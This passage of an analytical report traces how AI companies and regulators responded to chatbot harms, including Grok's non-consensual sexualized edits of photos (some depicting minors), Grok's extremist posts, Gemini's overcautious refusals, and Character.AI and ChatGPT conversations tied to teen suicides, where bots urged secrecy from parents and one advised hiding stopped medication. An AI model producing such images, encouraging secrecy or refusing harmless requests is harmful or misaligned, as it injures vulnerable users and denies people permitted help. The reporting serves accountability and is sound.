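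The best early measurement comes from Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X from December 25 to January 1, without selecting for content. About 8,500 users had requested them. A Google model classified each image, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the main proportions:

- 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women.
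- 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the children Grok depicted looked younger than five.
- 6% showed public figures, so most of the people in the images were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This figure covers harmless questions as well as requests for images, but it fits the examples in the report. Teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men then asked in the same thread for bikinis and worse.

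Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a 24-hour count in early January by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives an estimate of around three million from December 29 to January 9, including 23,000 that likely depicted minors. The two estimates differ, at about 160,000 and 250,000 images a day, but at either rate a week's delay meant more than a million more images.

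### What X changed in January

Governments joined in within days, so the order of events matters. These dates come from AI Forensics' timeline and press reports:

- January 2: French authorities open an investigation after lawmakers raise the matter.
- January 3: Musk says that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.
- January 5: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X and sets a firm deadline of January 9, as Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports. AI Forensics publishes its sample the same day.
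- January 8: The European Commission orders X to keep all its documents on Grok until the end of the year.
- January 9: X limits the making and editing of images to paying subscribers.
- January 10 and 11: Indonesia blocks Grok, and Malaysia follows a day later.
- January 12: Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- January 14: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation. Later that day X announces that it has stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.
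- January 16: Bonta orders xAI to stop creating and distributing such images.

The limit to paying users was a weak measure. Verified users' share of the images rose from 22% before the limit to virtually all afterwards, and AI Forensics objected that X had turned the restriction into a source of income. NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) found that people who didn't pay could still make a few requests before X invited them to subscribe for $8 a month. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called the arrangement insulting.

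Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because they considered its existing controls ineffective. According to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026), Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to both companies that month, and it said the block would stay until they had effective safeguards. In Brazil, the lawmaker Erika Hilton reported Grok to prosecutors and wanted its AI functions switched off during any investigation (Fortune, 2026).

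*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's January 14 announcement of two restrictions. The first was a ban on editing photographs, which applied to everyone, including subscribers. The second stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

The delay depends enormously on the starting date:

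| Counted from | To the limit to paying users | To the block on editing |
|---|---|---|
| First press report, May 6, 2025 | 248 days | 253 days |
| Start of AI Forensics' sample, December 25, 2025 | 15 days | 20 days |

Starting the second count on December 29, when the three-million estimate begins, would shorten it by four days. The longer count seems fairer here, with some allowance for scale, since Newcombe described only dozens of users making such requests in May and the image feature was new in late December. But xAI knew about the behavior, because Grok had begun to refuse these same requests in May. Either those refusals stopped working or the new feature bypassed them, and months later nobody had made sure that they still worked.

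Grok's output also began to change before X announced anything. NPR reviewed Grok's public images and found that it had stopped making pictures of scantily clad women several days into 2026, though it still sometimes produced men in bikinis. In a new sample that AI Forensics took on January 13 and 14, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. X had probably made at least one unannounced update by then.

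### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions worked fairly well on Grok's public X account but poorly elsewhere. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the most careful test, run by nine Reuters reporters. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. From January 14 to 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade them.

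On January 27 and 28 the reporters tried again, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). The drop from the earlier batch is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap of that size between such small batches would arise by chance about one time in ten. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the two batches.

The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Musk had argued that rival tools could undress people too and that the pressure on X amounted to censorship. The refusals weaken his claim about rival tools, but NPR cites a Wired report that people had used new image tools from Google and OpenAI to put women in bikinis, so rivals' safeguards could evidently fail.

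Other checks had similar results. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok's public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who got intimate pictures of himself for free. The website did not ask him for an account. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity.

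In June, five months after the restrictions, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which reported the finding, adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The pictures still online don't prove Grok could still make new ones, but the guides suggest it could.

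Part of the explanation is probably legal. AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and apps. Britain had a similar gap. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI itself was outside the scope of its investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. X made the biggest improvement to Grok on X, where these regulators had authority. But anyone could see the pictures there, so embarrassment would have led X to the same choice.

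### How the investigations ended

Most of them haven't ended.

| Investigator | Opened | Latest position | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | January 15, 2026 | violation found, June 11 | 147 days |
| Ofcom | January 12, 2026 | open, no finding, October 14 | 275 days |
| European Commission | January 26, 2026 | undecided, December 3 | 311 days |
| California's attorney general | January 14, 2026 | still investigating, February 17 | 34 days |

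In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's June 11 findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne concluded that both companies had broken PIPEDA, the country's privacy law for businesses. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he had recommended suspending the tool until the companies put protections in place. xAI accepted some of his recommendations, but the watchdog considered the violation ongoing, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. This is the only investigation known to have reached a finding, and it did not lead to all the changes the commissioner recommended.

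Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that an investigation can have an effect while it is still open. Ofcom noticed that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault unrelated to the reports about Grok. X changed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's powers to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, to ask a court to block its site probably helped. Ofcom dropped that part of the case without a finding and narrowed its work to illegal content.

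California's outcome is less clear. Bonta's order of January 16 came two days after X's main announcement, and The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that he gave xAI credit for steps it had already taken. He was still investigating a month later, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and no result has been reported since. In November, Oregon and Virginia went to court over the same images.

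Vergnolle (2026) wrote on December 3 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European case should have been among the easiest, because hardly anyone doubts that sexual images of children are illegal. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, and Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The criticism seems fair, although a ban on the tools might cover Grok's separate website, which the older law did not.

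### Grok's political posts

xAI could move much faster than it did over the undressed photographs. On May 14, 2025, eight days after Maiberg's report, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. Users noticed the same day, and the replies stopped within about a day. xAI explained on May 15 that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 the previous morning, Pacific time. It promised to publish the prompts, to require a review before employees could edit them, and to have staff monitoring Grok's answers around the clock.

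Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Within about a day of the first complaints, xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped the account from replying in text, and removed a system prompt instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On July 12 it apologized and blamed a software change that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

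In both cases xAI could undo a recent change outside the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their quick repairs. xAI had promised reviews and monitoring in May, but a new instruction still reached the public and went wrong in July.

The undressing of photographs was harder to stop because xAI had to give up part of a feature that it had advertised for its permissiveness. AI Forensics stresses that Grok did what it had been built to do in response to simple requests, without users having to trick it. Nobody had changed a prompt by accident. The cost of continuing has since grown. Clubic reports that SpaceX, now the owner of xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

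### Gemini's pictures of people

Google responded to a similar embarrassment within about two days but took half a year to fix the problem. On February 1, 2024, it gave its chatbot the ability to generate images, including images of people. Around February 20, users began sharing Gemini images that showed German soldiers of 1943 and the American founders as people of several races. Some also complained that it refused to depict white people. Google admitted the inaccuracies on February 21 and paused the generation of all images of people on February 22.

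In a blog post the next day, Google's Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks.

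Google announced on August 28 that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new model called Imagen 3, with paying customers getting access first. The pause had lasted 188 days. No government ordered the pause or the repair. Google acted because of press coverage, angry users and concern for its reputation. It chose to go without a popular function while it worked on the cause of the problem, which X never did with Grok's image editing.

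### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, two months after acting against Replika, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT made false statements about people. A leak ten days earlier had also exposed some customers' conversation titles and payment details.

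OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on March 31, a day after the order from the Garante, the country's data protection authority. On April 12 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the ban, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, which was 29 days after the order. It had added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' ages.

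The chatbot itself had hardly changed. OpenAI offered to delete false information about a person on request but said that correcting it was not yet technically possible. The order was very effective at producing forms and notices, which a company can write in a month, but much less effective at reducing invented facts, which come from the model.

### Meta's rules on children

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what its chatbots were allowed to say. One passage permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and called the passages mistaken. It had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier in the month.

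A reporter's questions led Meta to change the written rule before the story was published and the public could object, so the delay counted from publication was negative. Changing the chatbots took longer. Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry on August 15, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on August 25. On August 29, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them.

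Meta's response came 15 days after the Reuters story, but about four months after The Wall Street Journal reported in April that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Meta had tightened some controls at the time, much as xAI did in May.

### What the press achieved alone

The episodes look like this when sorted by whether a government had acted before the first change:

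| Behavior | Counted from | First change | Delay | Government action first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok undressing people, spring | May 6, 2025 | about May 7 | about 1 day | none known |
| Grok on "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | by May 15 | about 1 day | no |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | July 8, 2025 | by July 9 | about 1 day | no |
| Gemini's images of people | about February 20, 2024 | February 22 | about 2 days | no |
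| Meta's written rule on children | August 14, 2025 | before publication | below zero | no |
| Meta's chatbots with teenagers | August 14, 2025 | August 29 | 15 days | yes, inquiry and letter |
| Grok undressing people, winter | December 25, 2025 | January 9 | 15 days | yes, inquiry and deadline |
| ChatGPT's use of data in Italy | March 30, 2023 | March 31 | 1 day | yes, an order |

Governments mostly get involved when a company has not already dealt with the problem, so they end up with the harder cases. Slower responses in those cases therefore don't show that governments cause delay. Officials also learn about these problems from the press. Reporters had been covering the images for days when Ofcom wrote to X, and from then on press and government pressure can't be fully separated.

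Still, governments appear to have caused a few changes. The press had no power to make OpenAI leave Italy, and OpenAI added the form for objecting to training in response to a specific demand from the Garante. X fixed its age checks because Ofcom had asked about them. X banned generating images of people in underwear only in places where such images were illegal, so legislatures were responsible for the ban, or at least for where it applied.

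It is less clear that Ofcom prompted the limit to paying users. X introduced the limit on the day of Ofcom's deadline, but applied it worldwide, and Ofcom had no reason to want a paid version. X blocked editing after two countries had cut Grok off, and within hours of California's announcement. The pictures had already become much rarer by then, so California can hardly have caused the whole change. Earlier pressure from France, Britain and the European Commission may have had more effect.

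Press coverage by itself produced quick changes where the company could easily reverse something or was embarrassed by the result, but it did not ensure that the changes lasted. Press attention moved on after May 2025, and no one was responsible for checking in June or October whether Grok still refused.

### Whether the fix was already on its way

Companies sometimes say they were dealing with a problem before anyone forced them to. In November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia had sued, X said it "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections when people found ways to misuse it. Dupré, who reported the statement, counters that getting the situation under control took weeks.

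The fall in images of undressed people before January 14 supports X's account to some extent, because it shows that staff were at work before the formal announcement. A filter for edited photographs also takes time to build and test, so an outsider who sees a fix appear the day after an official's letter can easily give the letter too much credit.

"Promptly" is accurate only if the count starts in late December. X's statement also blamed users for working hard to get around its safeguards. But Grok complied with requests as plain as "put her in a tiny black bikini", one of Bouchaud's examples, and Reuters' reporters got the same result with ordinary sentences after the new protections were in place. A company already preparing a fix for its own reasons would have had little cause to enable part of it only where the law required it.

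Large platforms must report each year to the EU on the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that in one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which suggests that a large repair was probably not under way.

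On April 25, 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. A company doesn't usually build and release such a setting worldwide within four weeks of an order from one country, so OpenAI may well have been preparing it already. If so, the order could have affected the release date more than the decision to offer the setting. The order more likely prompted the age question, which OpenAI introduced for users in Italy, where the Garante had asked for it.

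## Lawsuits and new laws over harm to young and vulnerable users

Two American families sued chatbot developers over their sons' conversations with chatbots after the sons died by suicide. In both cases, the developer introduced partial measures within weeks but took about a year to introduce the largest one. Because these conversations are private, other people often don't learn of the harm until afterwards, whereas anyone on X in early January 2026 could see how Grok was altering other people's photographs.

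### Character.AI: from lawsuit to age limit

Character.AI is an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on October 22, 2024. According to an AP story carried by the radio station KPUG, she alleged that a chatbot had pulled him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide.

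Character.AI introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations on the day of the suit, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes another safeguard, which reacted to words related to suicide. Counted from the suit, the first change took less than a day. But such measures take longer than that to build and test, so Character.AI must have started earlier, perhaps because it already knew of the death. The changes came 237 days after the death, although the death was not itself a public objection.

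In December 2024, after two more families had sued, Character.AI gave teenagers a separate model. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, this model had tighter limits meant to prevent romantic or suggestive exchanges. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* notes that under-18s could still use the service.

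The separate model does not seem to have worked well. In September 2025 the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action published conversations between Character.AI's bots and accounts registered to children. Bots with adult personas pursued romances with the supposed children and told them to keep the relationship secret from their parents. One bot told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide it.

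On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and introduce a new system for checking ages, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that to zero. Teenagers could still use features without chat, such as making videos and stories with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The ban took effect 399 days after Garcia sued and 636 days after her son died.

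No court had ordered the change. California had passed a law on companion chatbots 16 days before the announcement, and the day before it, two US senators had proposed banning such chatbots for minors. *After teen death lawsuits* says that attention from officials likely pushed the company to act. The senators' bill came too late to explain a plan of this size, but the California law and the growing number of lawsuits are both plausible causes.

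How well the ban works depends on the age check, because a teenager who passes for an adult gets the adult service. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, but that questions remained about how the company would verify ages.

### ChatGPT: from lawsuit to parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

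He died 13 days before OpenAI released the flattering update that it soon withdrew, so the rollback returned users to a version of GPT-4o that was probably close to the one he had used. Users' complaints led OpenAI to remove a fault they could all see, but not the one his parents later described in court.

Public objections began before the suit. On August 6 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice about drugs, alcohol and suicide. Its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds. OpenAI replied that its work was ongoing and did not say how quickly it would fix the problems, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

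On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. This fault was in the model itself, so a new setting could not remove it. On September 16 the company announced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for under-18s. Josh Golin, director of the child advocacy group Fairplay (2025), replied that "just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens."

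OpenAI released the parental controls on September 29, 34 days after the suit and 54 days after the campaign group's report. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block use during certain hours, turn off some features and receive an alert in some emergencies. On October 3, OpenAI updated the default model to respond better to people in distress. The company estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%.

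In January 2026, OpenAI began using a program to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor, based on signals such as the account's age, the hours of use, the topics discussed and the age the user gave. On August 18, 2026, almost a year after the suit, the company announced ChatGPT for Teens, which adds study tools, more alerts and stricter rules on how human the chatbot may seem. It is a mode of ordinary ChatGPT that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

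### Which steps changed the answers

Some of these steps altered what the chatbots wrote, and others altered only who could use them or which options a parent had.

| Step | Date | Time since the family's suit | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: suicide prompts, limits on sexual content | October 22, 2024 | same day | answers, in part |
| Character.AI: separate model for teens | December 2024 | about 7 weeks | answers |
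| Character.AI: activity reports for parents | March 2025 | about 5 months | settings |
| Character.AI: end of open-ended chat under 18 | November 25, 2025 | 399 days | access |
| ChatGPT: parental controls | September 29, 2025 | 34 days | mostly settings |
| ChatGPT: updated default model | October 3, 2025 | 38 days | answers |
| ChatGPT: age prediction | January 2026 | about 5 months | which users get the teen rules |
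| ChatGPT for Teens | August 18, 2026 | 357 days | settings and some answers |

Character.AI first tried to change its chatbots' answers, then restricted access when that was not enough. OpenAI worked on both at once, and its October update also applied to adults. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and six of them concerned adults, whom parental controls and age checks would not have protected.

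Some outside evidence suggests that the update helped. In November 2025, Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed ChatGPT and three rival chatbots. They found that the chatbots had recently improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, the danger that the lawsuits were about, but still often failed to recognize other mental health conditions.

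Settings help less because someone has to use them. Common Sense Media says most families get no benefit from parental controls because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. A teenager who hides a crisis from a parent may also refuse to link their accounts.

### Why lawsuits work slowly

People can sue only once they know what happened. The Raines' son was in no state to make his conversations public himself, and his parents found them on his phone after he died. They sued 137 days after his death. Setzer's mother sued almost eight months after her son died.

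OpenAI may have had better information than Adam Raine's family. According to the Raines' complaint, its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while he was alive. If so, the company had the evidence months before anyone outside could object, but had no procedure for using it to help him.

Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were speech protected by the US Constitution. On May 21, 2025, seven months after Garcia sued, the judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of her claims go forward. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit by arguing that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

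It is hard to establish why one person took his own life, and a court should not assume that the last thing he read was the cause. But the 100 referrals are a weaker defense than they look, because they indicate that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a danger and still continued the conversation.

Courts may never decide the question for Character.AI, because in January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement compensates a family sooner than a trial would, but it produces no ruling on what a chatbot may say to a child, so it gives other developers no standard to follow.

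On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had filed for bankruptcy (Reuters, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney*, 2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company plans to keep running while it looks for a buyer, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent license to its technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the technology to survive under that license (*It's Time for Accountability*, 2026). Although the lawsuits contributed to the company's failure, its technology can still pass to an owner that no family has sued.

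### The companies' reasons for going gradually

Both developers had reasons worth considering for going slowly. OpenAI has said that its aims of treating adults as adults and protecting the privacy of conversations conflict with protecting teenagers. Some adults objected in September 2025, when OpenAI started sending emotional conversations to a more cautious model without asking users.

Guessing ages also produces many errors. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the program mistakes 1% of those adults for children, nine million adults would get the teenagers' version and have to prove their age to leave it. Waiting for more signals reduces these mistakes, but actual teenagers get weaker protection in the meantime.

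Character.AI's gradual reduction in hours had a different justification. People grieve when a company takes away a chatbot they are attached to, as users of Replika and GPT-4o did, and a teenager who depends on one may need time. Four weeks seems sensible for that, but the need for a gradual reduction doesn't explain the year that passed before the announcement. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it had relatively little to lose by dropping them.

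### The attorneys general's letter and the state lawsuits

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without waiting for a family to come forward with a chat transcript. On December 9, 2025, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to the makers of the main chatbots about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter lists 13 recipients, counting Luka and its app Replika separately.

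They listed harms to adults as well as children, including the deaths of a 76-year-old in New Jersey and a 35-year-old in Florida, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, poisonings, and hospital stays for psychosis. They also cited OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, which made its model's responses more flattering.

The letter contains 16 requests, and the companies had until January 16, 2026, 38 days later, to commit to them. Several concern the speed and openness of corrections:

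- Publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs, for example a response within 24 hours where the risk is high.
- Keep a public log of incidents and of what the company did about each.
- Describe the specific changes made to training data, further training and tests after a fault comes to light.
- Tell users promptly if they have received such outputs.
- Count complaints about sycophancy and publish the totals.
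- Recall a product if the company cannot stop the dangerous outputs.

If companies did all this, nobody would need to reconstruct response delays from news reports and apologies. But the 24-hour deadline would be hard to apply. The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, and they include any output in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Every chatbot regularly produces false statements, so the deadline would need a much narrower definition of high risk, which the attorneys general did not supply.

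The letter has no legal force. Its signers warned that companies without adequate safeguards might already be breaking laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy, and some have since sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 309 days after the letter, accusing the company of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for each age group. None of these suits is known to have changed a model yet.

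### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Legislatures have moved faster than the courts. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but their other requirements differ.

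| State | In effect | Notable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | in effect | reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| California, 2025 law | January 1, 2026 | protections for minors; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| Hawaii | in effect | evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Washington | 2027 | the chatbot may not claim to be human to anyone |
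| Oregon | 2027 | further help, based on clinical practice, if suicidal talk continues |
| Colorado and Georgia | 2027 | reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | 2027 | no companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island | 2027 | disclosure and crisis procedures |
| New York, 2026 law | January 1, 2027 | twelve kinds of output banned for minors |

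A developer can meet most of these requirements without changing the model. A reminder every three hours takes a few lines of code, and a classifier can add a hotline number to an answer. Connecticut's rule is much stricter because it concerns what a chatbot is capable of saying. Language models produce unpredictable answers, so a cautious company may decide that the only way to comply is to refuse minors altogether, as Character.AI did.

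Penalties vary too. New York can fine a company up to $15,000 a day under its 2025 law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. At that rate, a year of fines would total about $5.5 million, which would hurt a small startup far more than OpenAI. California's law may prove more expensive because it lets injured people sue, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could lead to large damage claims.

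New York's newer law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, regulates chatbots' answers more closely than the other eleven states' laws do. It forbids a chatbot to suggest to anyone under 18 that it is human or has a relationship with the user. It also bans flattery, sexual material and messages that encourage secrecy. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, it bans personal opinions and emotional appeals as well. The state's attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of the chatbot or the destruction of its data.

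Companies have 65 days between the signing of New York's law and its start date, though Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, considers the deadline unsettled. Brinsa also notes that the law can cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, and that every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult. Providers must offer several ways to check age, at least one of which doesn't rely on a government document (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

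The Business Council of New York State called the bill unworkable in a memo and said it would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behavior begins. These are fair concerns. The law has to distinguish flattery from encouragement, such as a tutor telling a child that an essay is good.

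California took another approach in September 2026, with a law that requires developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Audits suit this problem better than a list of forbidden phrases because they measure what the model does. Federal law still does not specifically require companies to test chatbots for child safety.

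Families can wait more than a year between filing a lawsuit and seeing a new law take effect. California's first law took effect 436 days after Garcia sued. New York's new law, which Matthew and Maria Raine supported, will take effect 493 days after they sued. After it was signed, the Raines said that their son's loss "did not need to happen."

### Whether ChatGPT for Teens worked

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT a moderate risk for teenagers in August 2025. In October, after OpenAI had added the parental controls, the group raised the rating to high risk, even though it found that the safeguards had improved. The group had also changed its tests, so the two ratings can't show whether ChatGPT got better or worse.

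Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, is much more informative because the testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch. They sent about 2,000 prompts from July 13 to August 17 and about 2,000 from August 25 to September 28, mostly from accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now.

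ChatGPT refused direct requests for sexual and romantic roleplay, and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. It had also refused the roleplay before the new mode launched, so those refusals can't be attributed to the mode. But the testers found failures in five areas.

**Crisis referrals.** The chatbot became less likely to name a hotline or a professional:

| Share of answers to the 201 crisis prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
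|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six answers and could easily be chance. The drop in answers naming a hotline is harder to dismiss, since a gap that large between two independent samples would arise by chance about one time in 40. The share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for questions on depression but rose from 4% to 58% for those on drugs and alcohol.

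The decline may be partly due to answers becoming about half as long. Almost all the earlier answers to crisis prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% of the later ones did. The testers acknowledge that any change to the underlying model between July and September would also affect the comparison. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the teen mode.

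OpenAI replied that its own, larger data show more hotline resources reaching under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true, because the total can rise when more teenagers talk about a crisis, even if each of them is less likely to see a hotline. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of those teenagers who saw one.

More referrals wouldn't necessarily be better, because a teenager who keeps seeing the same hotline number may stop reading it. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention disorders, though the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts called for one.

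**Alerts to parents.** The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, for up to an hour at a time. No parent received an alert about these new accounts. Two older accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered four alerts in total. One of the four, sent before the launch, came three days after the first disclosure that called for help.

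OpenAI objected that alerts take about three hours to activate after an account is linked, so most of this testing may have ended too soon, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That would invalidate part of the result, but Common Sense Media found that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than three hours. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings, so parents who linked an account because they were worried that evening would not have known about the wait.

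OpenAI announced the alerts for eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10, 23 days later.

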